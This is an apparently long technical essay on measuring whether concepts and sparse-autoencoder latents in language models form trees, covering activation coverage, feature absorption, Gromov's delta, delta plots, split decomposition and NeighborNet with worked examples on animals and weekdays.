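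### Squares that come from overlapping word lists

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such perpendicularity is trivial. This objection is strongest for the claim that "animal" is perpendicular to the difference between "mammal" and "bird". It is weaker for the claim that a parent is perpendicular to the difference between its child and itself. If two random vectors of equal length are perpendicular, subtracting one from the other gives a vector with a cosine of −0.71 to the one subtracted. Park and colleagues did find cosines far from zero when they replaced each parent with a random concept.

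A more serious problem is that every word in the child's list is also in the parent's. Park and colleagues showed that this overlap alone makes the difference nearly perpendicular to the parent, even when they shuffled the vectors among the words. To remove the artefact, they drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept. The cosines for the real vectors stayed near zero, but those for the shuffled vectors did not.

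Overlapping word lists could also produce the whole square. Suppose half of all animal words are mammals, half are sea animals and a quarter are both, and every word has a random vector in a high-dimensional space. Let each concept's vector be the average of its words' vectors. The offsets of mammal and sea animal from the animal vector are then perpendicular and equal in length. The vector for sea mammals is the fourth corner of the square plus an additional offset of the same length. This matches the second row of the table, even though the word vectors are random.

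To avoid this, one could estimate each concept by averaging a different set of words, such as "dog" and "horse" for mammal, "shark" and "squid" for sea animal, and "whale" and "dolphin" for the child. With random vectors, these averages would all be perpendicular, so finding a square would be evidence about the model.

WordNet has few suitable cases. Koeva and Hristov found 1,305 pairs of parents, only 40 of which had three or more children in common. Few of the children are likely to have 50 words of their own in a model's vocabulary. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method also handles only single-token words, which excludes names such as "Babe Ruth". That paper extends the study of hierarchy to such names and to a model's intermediate layers. Names could supply more cases, because most people belong to several classes at once.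 Babe Ruth, for example, was a baseball player and an American.

### Parallelograms in a dictionary

The closest evidence from sparse autoencoders comes from *The Geometry of Concepts*, in which Li, Michaud and colleagues found groups of dictionary directions that form parallelograms and trapezoids. These generalise the well-known example of man, woman, king and queen, where one side of the parallelogram changes sex and the other adds royalty.

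The words man, woman, king and queen show that two attributes can add, but they do not form two parents with a shared child. Queen is a kind of woman but not a kind of king, and the other three are not all kinds of man. An inheritance square would need concepts such as person, woman, monarch and queen. A search for parallelograms therefore needs a second step to check which concepts contain which.

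Li and colleagues also report that the parallelograms improved greatly when they removed directions for irrelevant properties such as word length. "King" is one letter longer than "man", for example, but "queen" and "woman" are equally long, so a length direction distorts the parallelogram. A search could therefore miss a parallelogram because an irrelevant property has distorted it.

### Inferring parents from firing

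We can also look for parents without using geometry, by recording when latents fire. The usual measure is what Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. For a possible parent *A* and child *B*, it is

coverage = (tokens on which *A* and *B* both fire) / (tokens on which *B* fires).

Latent *A* is a candidate parent of latent *B* if *A*'s coverage of *B*, the share of *B*'s tokens on which *A* also fires, exceeds a chosen threshold. If the whale latent fires on 200 tokens and the mammal latent fires on 195 of them, the mammal latent's coverage of the whale latent is 97.5%. Coverage depends on direction, since the whale latent fires on only a small share of the tokens that activate the mammal latent.

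To check whether *B* has several parents, one would first list every latent that covers *B*, except near-duplicates, which *B* also covers. One would then remove each candidate that covers another candidate. For example, the animal latent covers both whale and mammal, so it is a grandparent of whale. If at least two candidates remain, *B* appears to have several parents.

No published study appears to have counted the latents with several parents in a whole dictionary, so their share is unknown. Cao and colleagues came close when they compared autoencoders. They used coverage to choose children for each parent in a sample, so the same latent could appear under two parents. But they scored each pair separately and did not report how many children had more than one parent.

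Coverage can produce false parents by chance. A latent that fires on 20% of all tokens will cover about 20% of an unrelated latent's tokens. If the threshold is 50% and each possible child fires only ten times in the sample, the frequent latent would exceed the threshold by chance in about 0.6% of cases, giving it roughly 150 false children in a dictionary of 24,000 latents. With 100 firings per child, it would have almost none.

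More data would not remove every false parent, however. Cao and colleagues found a meaningless latent in GPT-2 small that had perfect coverage of most of the interpretable latents they examined. If it fired independently of them, its coverage would be only about 20%, so the overlap must be systematic. Dividing coverage by how often the parent fires overall would help to rank the candidates. Perfect coverage is only five times this latent's normal firing rate, but it is a thousand times the normal rate of a mammal latent that fires on one token in a thousand.

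### How absorption erases a parent

Coverage can also miss real parents, because the penalty on firing encourages absorption. Suppose a whale token has the activation *g* + *p* + *q* + *r*, and the dictionary has a separate latent for each part. All four latents fire with strength 1, for a total of 4. Now add a fraction δ of *q* to the whale latent's direction, and let the sea-animal latent fire with strength 1 − δ on whale tokens. Their combined output is

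(1 − δ)*q* + (*r* + δ*q*) = *q* + *r*,

so the reconstruction is still exact, but the total firing strength has fallen to 4 − δ. A penalty on total strength therefore favours raising δ to 1, where the sea-animal latent is silent on whales. A penalty on the number of active latents also favours δ = 1, because three latents then do the work of four.

Because any firing above zero counts, the sea-animal latent's coverage stays at 100% until δ reaches 1, when it drops to zero. If the whale latent absorbs only the sea-animal part, whale appears to have one parent, mammal, and fits into a tree. If it also absorbs the mammal part, whale appears to have no parents in the firing record.

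Raising the activation strength at which a latent counts as firing can make this worse. It would remove the false link between Cao and colleagues' latents for time words and politics, but also a true parent that partial absorption had weakened.

The absorbed part stays in the dictionary as part of the child's direction. Without absorption, the four directions are *g*, *p*, *q* and *r*, which are all perpendicular. They therefore fit a star, and only the firing record links whale to its parents. With full absorption at every level, the directions are *g*, *g* + *p*, *g* + *q* and *g* + *p* + *q* + *r*. These contain the square, but no two of the latents need to fire together on a whale token. A search that uses only firing or only directions can therefore miss a second parent that the other kind of search would find.

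Park and colleagues suggest that dictionaries should represent the broad concept and the differences below it, such as "animal" and "mammal minus animal", because these are easier to separate. A dictionary arranged this way has no absorption. If an autoencoder learned this arrangement, its dictionary directions would form a star, so an analyst would have to look for second parents in the firing record or the model's activations.

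### Taking one latent apart

A latent's direction sometimes combines several features. Cao and colleagues cite Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) on this feature composition, in which a dictionary has one latent for "red triangle" where it could have had separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Leask and colleagues try to split such directions with a meta-SAE, a second sparse autoencoder trained on the dictionary directions of the first. It rebuilds each direction as a sum of a few vectors from a new dictionary, so it can break one latent into several broader ones.

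A meta-SAE could detect multiple inheritance in a dictionary with heavy absorption. If a whale latent has the direction *g* + *p* + *q* + *r*, the meta-SAE might return parts for animal, mammal and sea animal. But if the latent's direction is only *r*, it contains no parent component to find, even though the model represents whales the same way in both cases. Failing to find several parts is therefore poor evidence that a concept has only one parent.

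The parts of a concept's direction may also be associations instead of parents. A direction for "hospital" might contain a part for buildings and a part for illness, but a hospital is a kind of building, not a kind of illness. One could test a proposed parent by training a linear probe on its other children. For example, one could train a sea-animal probe on sharks and squid, then apply it to whales. The probe has no penalty on firing, so absorption cannot stop it from firing on whales. It could still respond to an association, such as talk of the ocean, so the test would also need sentences about sailors and ships, on which a true sea-animal probe should score low.

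## How can one measure how far a set of distances is from a tree?

Measured distances almost never meet the four-point condition exactly (*A Stochastic Local Search algorithm for distance-based phylogeny reconstruction*, 2010), so researchers take sets of four items, which phylogeneticists call quartets, and score how much the two largest sums differ. The two most common scores can disagree about the same data, and both depend on whether the distances are squared.

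### Scores for one quartet

Sort the three sums so that *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ *s*₃. Gromov's delta, named after the mathematician Mikhail Gromov, is

δ = (*s*₃ − *s*₂) / 2.

In a tree metric, every quartet's deviation from the four-point condition is 0. *Computational Tools for Evaluating Phylogenetic and Hierarchical Clustering Trees* (2010) proposes measuring how treelike a set of points is by δ, the largest deviation of any quartet. Doubling every distance doubles δ, so to compare sets of different scales, one can divide δ by the diameter, the largest distance in the set.

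Holland, Huber and colleagues (2002), in *δ Plots*, introduced a way to check biological distances for treelikeness before building a tree. It uses a ratio, which Potts and Schliep compute in their code as

(*s*₃ − *s*₂) / (*s*₃ − *s*₁).

The ratio runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on the unit of distance. In a tree, *s*₂ − *s*₁ is twice the length of the middle edge, which separates one pair from the other. The ratio therefore compares the misfit with the evidence that this edge exists.

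| Four items | The three sums | δ | δ / diameter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, owl, hawk on the tree | 7, 11, 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corners of a square with sides of 1 | 2, 2, 2.83 | 0.414 | 0.293 | 1 |
| The seasons on a ring | 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mouse, wolf, wren, eagle on a rectangle | 2, 4, 4.47 | 0.236 | 0.106 | 0.19 |

The square, which a concept with two parents can produce, gets the highest possible ratio because its two smaller sums are equal, so no single pairing is best. The rectangle gets a low ratio because it is twice as long as it is wide. A tree that separates mammals from birds reproduces most of the rectangle's distances fairly well.

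### Scores for a whole set

A set of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)/24 quartets. To combine their scores, the standard definition of δ for a whole set takes the largest one. Yim and Gilbert (2024), in *Fitting trees to ℓ1-hyperbolic distances*, point out that the largest score cannot distinguish a single cycle from a large tree with one cycle in it, and they recommend averages.

The average δ, by contrast, can be close to 0, the value for a perfect tree, even when the data contain a ring. Suppose 96 more items hang in a tree from spring, one of the four seasons on the ring. The worst-case δ is still 1. But only quartets made up of summer, autumn, winter and either spring or one of the added items have a δ above 0, and there are 97 of these among 3,921,225 quartets. The average δ is therefore about 0.00002.

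Sampling makes this harder to detect. The seven weekdays have only 35 quartets, but 1,000 items have about 41 billion. Paradis warns in *delta.plot* that computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of items, so most researchers score a random sample. In the example with the seasons, a sample of 2,000 quartets has only about a 5% chance of including any of the 97. In *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning about a large tree with four extra points far from the rest. They sample small batches of items and find that this works well on many graphs, but their proof assumes that the distances are independent random numbers.

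Random sampling won't work for a dictionary of 25,000 latents with one latent per weekday, because only about two quartets in a quadrillion would consist entirely of weekdays. One has to group the latents first and score each group separately.

A delta plot is a histogram of the ratios for all quartets, so it shows whether a middling average comes from many middling ratios or from a mixture of low and high ones. Paradis's function also returns the mean ratio for each item across all quartets containing it, which can show that one item causes most of the misfit.

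None of these scores describes the tree itself. Katsman and Gilbert (2024) object in *Shedding Light on Problems with Hyperbolic Graph Learning* that δ is 0 for every tree, however it branches. A chain of numbers, a star with no levels and a deep taxonomy all score 0.

### Directions that are nearly equidistant

Unrelated features can have a δ close to 0. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of 0, so the distance between unit vectors along them is almost always within 0.05 of √2. When all the distances in a set are nearly equal, the three sums for any quartet are nearly equal too, which makes δ small. Such distances fit a star, which is a tree with no hierarchy.

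For random directions, the expected δ is about 0.009, or 0.007 after dividing by the diameter. The cosines of random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√2,048, or 0.022, and each sum of two distances has about the same standard deviation. The largest of three independent normal values exceeds the middle one by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and δ is half that gap.

By contrast, the ratio averages 0.5 if the three sums vary independently and symmetrically around the same value, because the middle sum is as likely to be close to the largest as to the smallest. For normally distributed noise, the delta plot is almost flat, with slightly more quartets in the middle than at the ends. A perfect star has three equal sums, which would make the ratio 0/0, so Potts and Schliep set it to 0 in that case. Even a tiny amount of noise of this kind then moves the average from 0 to 0.5.

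An average ratio of 0.5 does not show that the features form a ring, either. The table compares random directions with seven weekdays spaced evenly on a circle, using straight-line distances.

| Seven items | Average δ / diameter | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves of a tree with a branch in every quartet | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions in 2,048 dimensions | about 0.007 | about 0.5 |
| Weekdays on a circle | 0.147 | 0.44 |

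Using the ratio and δ together separates the tree, the circle and the noise. The ratio alone makes the circle look slightly more treelike than the noise, and δ alone makes the noise look almost as treelike as the tree.

Near-equidistance can also hide a real misfit. Suppose each corner of the unit square gets its own offset, perpendicular to the square and to the other offsets. With offsets of length 1, δ divided by the diameter falls from 0.293 to 0.134, and with offsets of length 3 it falls to 0.025, although the square is still there and the ratio is still 1. In a language model, such offsets could come from what is specific to each word or from noise in the prompts. Averaging each word's activations over many prompts reduces the noise but not the word-specific part. Noise offsets are also only roughly perpendicular to one another, so large ones make the ratio noisier too and pull its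 average towards 0.5.

### Plain or squared distances

When each concept's vector is its parent's vector plus an offset perpendicular to every other offset, the squared distances between concepts are path lengths in a tree whose edge lengths are the squared lengths of the offsets. The unsquared distances are the square roots of these path lengths, and taking square roots does not generally preserve the four-point condition.

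The damage is greatest when the offsets have very different lengths. Suppose the offsets for mammal, bird, cat and owl have length 1, and those for dog and hawk have length 4, so that dog and hawk lie much farther from their parents than cat and owl do.

| Pairing | Sum of squared distances | Sum of distances |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog and owl–hawk | 34 | 8.25 |
| Cat–owl and dog–hawk | 38 | 7.83 |
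| Cat–hawk and dog–owl | 38 | 8.72 |

The squared distances fit the tree exactly, but the plain distances have a δ of 0.24 and a ratio of 0.53, even though the hierarchy is perfect and there is no noise. Many tree-building algorithms use a weaker condition, which *A Stochastic Local Search algorithm for distance-based phylogeny reconstruction* describes: the two pairs on opposite sides of a branch should give the smallest sum. With plain distances, the smallest sum comes from pairing cat with owl and dog with hawk, which suggests the wrong tree.

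Squared distances aren't always the better choice. For the numbers 1 to 4 on a line, the plain distances fit a tree, but the three sums of squared distances are 2, 8 and 10, which gives a δ of 1. Temperatures or ages on a straight line would therefore fit a tree with plain distances but not with squared ones. Squared distances suit the hypothesis of perpendicular offsets, while plain distances suit a hypothesis about lengths along lines and branches. One should choose between them before looking at the scores, or report both.

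With squared distances, the quartet test is also a test of angles. If *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the four vectors and pairing *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* gives the smallest sum, expanding the squares gives

δ = |(*a* − *b*) · (*c* − *d*)|.

So δ is 0 exactly when the difference between cat and dog is perpendicular to the difference between owl and hawk. This is close to the property that Park and colleagues tested. Unrelated vectors in high dimensions nearly satisfy it too, so supporting a claim of hierarchy also requires *s*₁ to be clearly smaller than the other two sums.

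Cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, counts as a squared distance because, for two vectors of length 1, it is exactly half the squared straight-line distance. An analyst who switches from straight-line to cosine distances between such vectors therefore changes the hypothesis being tested, perhaps unintentionally.

Squared distances also give a simple example of the mean ratio per item. Suppose dog, cow, shark, squid, sparrow, eagle and whale each have their own offset of length 1, plus an offset of length 1 for each of the categories mammal, sea animal and bird that they belong to. All the offsets are perpendicular, and whale has two category offsets. Only eight of the 35 quartets fail. Each consists of whale, one land mammal, one other sea animal and one bird, and has a ratio of 1. Whale is in all eight and has a mean ratio of 0.4, while every other item is in four and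 has a mean of 0.2.

### The Hyperbolicity Atlas

*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) is the largest attempt to apply δ to language models. Yang, Hu and colleagues studied ten open models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from four standard test sets on mathematics, programming, pronouns and truthfulness. For each prompt and layer, they took the activations of all the prompt's tokens, sampled 2,000 quartets of tokens and computed δ divided by the diameter, using straight-line distances. This gave 818,904 measurements.

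Yang and colleagues report that the score depends most on layer depth. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the median score was 0.995 or 0.996 in the middle layers on all four test sets, then fell to between 0.55 and 0.68 in the final layer. Every model's score dropped somewhat at the end. Model size had little effect on the score, while specialised training had more. On programming prompts, the final-layer median was 0.676 for the base model and 0.438 for the version trained on code. They suggest that the middle layers represent many kinds of relation at once, which no single tree can fit, and that the final layers compress them into the information needed to predict the next token.

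The paper's formula cannot give these numbers. For any distances that obey the triangle inequality, δ is at most half the diameter, and the ring of seasons reaches that limit. A median of 0.995 is almost twice the limit.

Straight-line distances have a lower limit still. Let *p* and *q* be the two distances in the largest sum. Ptolemy's inequality, which Petrov and Salimov list among the conditions on four points, holds for all straight-line distances. It limits *pq* to the product of the two distances in one of the other sums plus the product of the two in the remaining sum. Since the product of two numbers is at most the square of half their total,

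*pq* ≤ *s*₁²/4 + *s*₂²/4 ≤ *s*₂²/2.

If *p* and *q* both equal the diameter *D*, then *s*₃ is 2*D* and *s*₂ is at least √2 *D*, so δ is at most (2 − √2)*D*/2, or about 0.293*D*. When *p* or *q* is smaller, this inequality and the triangle inequality together keep δ below the same limit. The unit square reaches this limit.

Every median in the paper's tables exceeds the limit of 0.293; the lowest is 0.310. Yang and colleagues could not have got these values by taking either the average or the maximum over their 2,000 quartets, because the limit applies to each quartet. Doubling the score would raise the limit only to 0.586, still far below 0.995. The comparisons can't be trusted either, because the reported drop of 0.446 on mathematics prompts is larger than the whole range that the formula allows.

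The paper gives no other definition that would explain the values, so either the code computed something else or the numbers contain an error. Without knowing which, one cannot conclude anything from the plateau in the middle layers or the drop at the end.

Even corrected values would not show whether a model's concepts form a tree, because the points are the tokens of one prompt and their distances may reflect grammar, word order and repetition. For example, a prompt may mention a whale but no other animal, and its tokens then give no information about how the model represents whales relative to other mammals and sea animals.

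### Fitting a tree and reading the errors

One can also fit a tree and compare its path lengths with the original distances. The differences, or residuals, are in the same units as the distances, so they are easier to interpret than δ. They also show which distances the tree fits badly. In the first weekday tree that average linkage produced, the largest residuals were 1.33, for Sunday–Monday and Thursday–Friday, the two places where the tree's top division cut the ring.

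The two approaches constrain each other. If a tree reproduces every distance to within ε, each sum is wrong by at most 2ε, so the two largest sums differ by at most 4ε. The largest residual of any tree is therefore at least δ/2. In the other direction, Yim and Gilbert cite Gromov's proof that some tree has no residual larger than

2δ × log₂(*n* − 2),

with the logarithm rounded up to a whole number. For seven weekdays on a circle of radius 1, the worst δ is 0.386, so the best tree must misplace at least one pair by 0.19 or more. Gromov's upper limit is 2.3, which is more than the diameter of 1.95 and therefore useless here. A large δ rules out a good tree, but a moderate δ doesn't guarantee one.

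This gap can be wide in practice. In a network of 3,158 airports, the worst-case δ is only 1 and the longest route has 12 steps. Neighbour joining, a standard method in phylogenetics, builds a tree by repeatedly joining two items or groups. Its tree for this network got the distance between at least one pair of airports wrong by 4.18 steps.

Large residuals can also come from the algorithm used to fit the tree. Yim and Gilbert note that finding the best tree is computationally intractable for most ways of measuring the error, so every practical method is approximate. Houedry and colleagues compared several methods on cosine distances between the gene activity of 3,005 cells, where the largest distance was 0.87. The largest residual was 0.66 with one method, 0.51 with neighbour joining and 0.24 with their own, which first adjusts the distances to reduce δ. They tuned their method separately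 for each data set, which may have widened the gap. Still, an analyst who had tried only one of the other methods might have rejected a tree that fits fairly well. On a second data set, with 396 items and a largest distance of 0.99, even Houedry and colleagues' method left a residual of 0.70.

### What to compare the scores with

One needs to compare δ, the ratio or the residual with the values expected from data of the same size and spread whose structure is known, because no cutoff separates trees from everything else. The right comparison depends on the claim.

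The simplest comparison is with shuffled distances. One assigns the numbers in the table to random pairs of items and recomputes the scores, many times over. If the real distances are much more treelike than the shuffled ones, they have some structure, but it need not be a tree. Points on a straight line would pass, for example. Distances can also fail the comparison and still have structure. The weekdays on a circle of radius 1 have an average δ of 0.286, which falls to about 0.26 after shuffling, so a perfectly ordered ring can look slightly less treelike than a random table. Shuffled distances may also violate the triangle inequality, in which case no set of points could have produced them.

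A stricter comparison uses random points with the same spectrum, meaning the same amount of variation along each principal component. Each item gets a random position along each component, which preserves the effective number of dimensions but destroys any order or grouping. The number of dimensions matters because random directions are closer to equidistant in higher dimensions, which lowers δ. For random directions spread evenly over *k* dimensions, the average δ is roughly 0.3/√*k* of the typical distance, which is 0.007 for 2,048 dimensions but 0.067 for 20. A set of features that scores 0.03 therefore looks much less treelike than random directions in the full 2,048-dimensional space, but if nearly all of its variation lies in 20 dimensions, it is more treelike than chance.

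To claim that features do not form a tree, one needs to compare them with data that do. Yim and Gilbert took simulated trees, added 500 random edges to each and chose the lengths of these edges to keep δ below about 0.2. On one such tree, with 585 nodes, neighbour joining had an average error of 0.03. On a real network of 452 nodes that researchers often treat as hierarchical, its average error was 0.30. Because the simulated trees were almost perfect by design, the comparison shows that the real network is far from a clean tree, but not whether a noisier tree would have the same error.

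Simulated features should also have a realistic geometry. Katsman and Gilbert generate them from the top of a tree downwards, with

child = γ × parent + noise,

where the noise is an independent random vector in 1,000 dimensions. When γ is 1, each child adds a nearly perpendicular offset to its parent, so the squared distances nearly form the intended tree. When γ is 0, the features are unrelated and nearly equidistant. Both cases have a low δ relative to the diameter, but the ratio is near 0 for quartets with a clear branch in the first case and averages about 0.5 in the second. Katsman and Gilbert built these data to test graph-learning methods, but the same recipe can be used to check whether a quartet score detects a hierarchy of known strength.

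For a real set of concepts, one could fit a tree to the distances, generate a thousand sets of points from that tree with perpendicular offsets and added noise, and score each set. If the real set scores worse than nearly all of them, noise around that tree is an unlikely explanation. One has to estimate the amount of noise from repeated measurements, such as the differences between two independent sets of prompts for the same words. Estimating it from the residuals of the fitted tree would count any ring or second parent as noise, and the simulated sets would then score as badly as the real one.

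## How do split networks show the conflict that a tree hides?

The δ and ratio scores measure how badly a set of distances fits a tree, but they don't show which groupings the tree leaves out. A split network can show these by putting groupings that cannot share a tree into one diagram, where longer edges mean stronger support from the distances. Phylogeneticists use split networks for organisms that hybridise or exchange genes, but the methods need only a table of distances, so they also work on a model's features.

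### Splits and trees

A split divides a set of items into two non-empty groups. Removing one edge of a tree breaks the tree in two, so every edge gives a split, and the length of the edge is the weight of the split. The path between two items crosses exactly those edges whose splits separate them. The distance between items *x* and *y* is therefore

*d*(*x*, *y*) = Σ *w*(*S*),

where *w*(*S*) is the weight of split *S*, and the sum runs over the splits that put *x* and *y* in different groups. The formula still gives a distance when the splits do not come from a tree.

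We can split dog, whale, shark and sparrow by separating the mammals (dog–whale | shark–sparrow) or the sea animals (whale–shark | dog–sparrow). Each group in one split shares one animal with each group in the other. Two splits are incompatible if all four overlaps between their groups contain at least one item, and compatible otherwise. No tree can contain two incompatible splits, because removing two edges from a tree leaves only three pieces, and the four overlaps would need four.

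Kagy and Sullivant (2024) state the Splits Equivalence Theorem in *Equidistant Circular Split Networks*. A set of splits fits one tree exactly when every two of them are compatible, and that tree is unique.

### Two incompatible splits make a box

In a split network, each split appears as one or more parallel edges of equal length, and removing all of them separates the split's two groups of items. If two splits are incompatible, their edges form a box, and the items in each of the four overlaps between their groups lie at or beyond a different corner. Bryant and Moulton (2004), in *Neighbor-Net*, explain that the distance between two items is the length of a shortest path between them, which crosses exactly one edge of each split that separates them.

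For four items, the box has sides (*s*₃ − *s*₁)/2 and (*s*₃ − *s*₂)/2, where *s*₁ ≤ *s*₂ ≤ *s*₃ are the three sums in the four-point condition. The shorter side is δ, and the ratio score is δ divided by the longer side.

| Four items | The three sums | Longer side | Shorter side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog, owl, hawk on the tree | 7, 11, 11 | 2 | 0 |
| The seasons on a ring | 2, 2, 4 | 1 | 1 |
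| Mouse, wolf, wren, eagle on a rectangle | 2, 4, 4.47 | 1.24 | 0.24 |

For the tree, the box collapses into a single edge. For the seasons, it is a square with one season at each corner. For the rectangle, the longer sides separate mammals from birds and the shorter sides separate small animals from large ones, so the distances support the split between mammals and birds about five times as strongly as the split by size. An edge of length 0.38 connects each animal to its corner.

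The box's sides differ from the rectangle's sides of 2 and 1 because distances in the box follow its edges, whereas straight-line distances cut across the rectangle. Squared distances give a box with sides of 4 and 1, the squares of the rectangle's sides, and no extra edges. This works whenever each attribute adds its own perpendicular offset to a vector, because each offset becomes a split weighted by its squared length. If whale inherits one offset from mammal and another from sea animal, then animal, mammal, sea animal and whale form a box. An offset specific to whale becomes an extra edge at whale's corner.

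### Split decomposition

Bandelt and Dress (1992), in *Split Decomposition*, introduced a method that writes a table of distances as a sum of weighted splits plus a remainder. It gives each split an isolation index, which measures how clearly the distances separate the two groups. Take two items *a* and *a*′ from one group and *b* and *b*′ from the other, allowing *a* = *a*′ or *b* = *b*′. Writing *ab* for the distance between *a* and *b*, compute

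½ [ max(*aa*′ + *bb*′, *ab* + *a*′*b*′, *ab*′ + *a*′*b*) − (*aa*′ + *bb*′) ].

The isolation index is the smallest value over all such choices. The method keeps a split only if its index is above zero, and uses the index as the split's weight.

In the ring of weekdays, for example, distances are counted in steps. One test of the split between Monday through Wednesday and the other four days compares Monday and Wednesday with Thursday and Sunday. The distances within the groups add up to 2 + 3 = 5, and the largest sum across them is 3 + 3 = 6. Half the difference is ½, and no other choice of days gives less, so the index is ½. For the split between Monday and Tuesday and the other five days, the test compares that pair with Wednesday and Sunday. The distances within the groups add up to 1 + 3 = 4, and the largest sum across them is 2 + 2 = 4, so the index is 0 and the method rejects the split.

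Testing every possible split would take too long for a large set, so the method adds items one at a time, as Roch and Wang (2017) describe in *Circular Networks from Distorted Metrics*. It tries each new item on each side of every split found so far, and also tests the split that separates the new item from all earlier ones.

The splits that it keeps can be incompatible, but they are always weakly compatible, which means that they divide any four items into pairs in at most two of the three possible ways. It therefore can't keep all the splits for some combinations of attributes, such as being a mammal, living in the sea and being large. A sea otter is a mammal that lives in the sea, a horse is a large mammal, a shark is large and lives in the sea, and a sparrow has none of the three attributes. Together, the attributes divide these four animals into pairs in all three ways.

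Suppose each attribute adds a perpendicular offset of length 1. Any two of the animals differ in two attributes, so all the squared distances are 2. Three splits of weight 1, one for each attribute, reproduce these distances, but so does a star in which an edge of length 1 joins each animal to the centre. Split decomposition returns the star, which doesn't show the attributes. Bandelt and Dress (1992), in *A canonical decomposition theory for metrics on a finite set*, acknowledge that different sums of splits can give the same distances. They get a unique answer by restricting which sums they allow.

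When eight animals cover every combination of the three attributes, no split has a positive index, so the whole table of distances ends up in the remainder. A large remainder can therefore indicate structure that weakly compatible splits cannot express, although noise can also produce one.

The isolation index is a minimum over choices of four items, so a single noisy choice can reduce it to zero, and larger sets contain more such choices. Bryant and Moulton re-examined 110 sequences of one *Salmonella* gene for which split decomposition had returned a tree, and their own method produced a network with many boxes. A tree from split decomposition is therefore weak evidence that a large set of items is treelike.

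### NeighborNet

Bryant and Moulton's method, NeighborNet, first puts the items in a circular order, then considers only splits that cut the circle into two arcs. Bryant and Huson (2023) explain in *NeighborNet* that the method finds this order by adapting neighbour joining but keeping each group as a chain with two ends, so an item can have a neighbour on each side.

Every item starts as its own group. While *m* groups remain, the algorithm chooses the two groups *P* and *Q* that minimise

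(*m* − 2)*D*(*P*, *Q*) − Σ *D*(*P*, *R*) − Σ *D*(*Q*, *R*),

where *D* is the average distance between the ends of two groups. The first sum runs over every group except *P*, and the second over every group except *Q*. The result is low for two groups that are close to each other and far from the rest. A similar calculation determines which ends to join. The algorithm then updates the distances from the ends of the new chain, using weighted averages that include the items now inside it. When only one chain is left, joining its ends completes the circle. Levy and Pachter (2011), in *The Neighbor-Net Algorithm*, show that this amounts to a greedy search for a short round trip through all the items.

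A circle of *n* items has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 splits into two arcs. NeighborNet gives these splits the non-negative weights that minimise the sum of squared differences between the original distances and those in the network. There are as many weights as distances, and Bryant and Huson note that the matrix linking them is invertible. So if negative weights were allowed, any circular order would reproduce any table of distances perfectly, and a good fit would not be informative. Bryant and Moulton also warn against allowing negative weights and then deleting them, since the remaining weights would often be far too large.

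The network reproduces the distances exactly when they satisfy the Kalmanson condition, which *Consistency of the Neighbor-Net Algorithm* proves is enough for NeighborNet to find a suitable order. The condition is that for any four items *i*, *j*, *k*, *l* in circular order,

*d*(*i*, *j*) + *d*(*k*, *l*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*j*, *l*) and

*d*(*i*, *l*) + *d*(*j*, *k*) ≤ *d*(*i*, *k*) + *d*(*j*, *l*).

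The Kalmanson condition requires the pairing whose lines cross inside the circle to have the largest sum, or tie for it. The four-point condition is stricter because it also requires the two largest sums to be equal, so every tree metric satisfies the Kalmanson condition. Some order always works for four items, but with five or more, the same order has to work for every set of four.

Straight-line distances between points on a circle also satisfy the condition, because the diagonals of a convex quadrilateral are together longer than either pair of opposite sides. This argument applies only to points around a convex shape in a plane. Bryant and Huson warn that straight-line distances in general are poorly suited to NeighborNet.

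Finding the order takes time proportional to *n*³, as neighbour joining does, but estimating the weights is slower in practice. In 2004, Bryant and Moulton could analyse more than 300 items in a few minutes on a laptop. Bryant and Huson tested improved methods on up to 1,000 items (about 500,000 weights), and say that several thousand items can still take prohibitively long. Analysts can use *Fast-nnt*, a Rust translation of the standard SplitsTree programs, from Python or R.

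### The week as seven splits

The week has seven blocks of three consecutive days, from Monday–Wednesday to Sunday–Tuesday. Each block defines a split between its three days and the other four. If each split has a weight of ½, the splits together reproduce the ring distances exactly.

| Two days | Splits that separate them | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2 | 1 |
| Two steps apart | 4 | 2 |
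| Three steps apart | 6 | 3 |

For example, only two blocks contain exactly one of Monday and Tuesday. They are Saturday–Monday and Tuesday–Thursday.

Two of these splits are incompatible whenever their blocks overlap, since each block contains a day the other lacks and at least two days lie outside both. Each block overlaps four of the others, so 7 × 4 / 2 = 14 of the 21 pairs are incompatible. A tree can contain only splits whose blocks do not overlap. Three non-overlapping blocks would need nine days, so a tree can contain at most two of the seven splits.

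A tree that keeps Monday–Wednesday and Thursday–Saturday has to drop the other five groups of three consecutive days. The average-linkage tree that cut the week into Monday–Thursday and Friday–Sunday keeps only one of the seven, Friday–Sunday. Its smaller groups, such as Monday–Tuesday, have an isolation index of zero.

Devadoss and Petti represent such splits as diagonals of a polygon whose sides are the items. Two splits are incompatible exactly when their diagonals cross. For the days of the week, the seven diagonals form a seven-pointed star with 14 crossings. Each crossing becomes a box in the flat drawing of the network, and the days appear around the outside in calendar order. Average linkage could return 14 different trees for the week, depending on how it broke ties. NeighborNet returns the same seven weighted splits however it breaks ties, because only calendar order fits the distances.

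With straight-line distances, the same ring needs all 21 splits into two arcs. On a circle of radius 1, each split that separates three neighbouring days from the rest has weight 0.19, each that separates two has weight 0.15, and each that separates one has weight 0.09. The network still shows the conflict between blocks, but it is more crowded, even without noise.

### Attributes that do not fit on a circle

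NeighborNet always returns a circular order, even when none fits the data. For example, the vectors for dog, dogs, owl, owls, shark and sharks might support four splits, three that each separate one animal from the other two and one that separates singulars from plurals. For all four to appear, each singular would have to be next to its plural on the circle, with all the singulars on one arc. But only the two singulars at the ends of the arc can be next to their plurals, so the network has to leave out at least one split.

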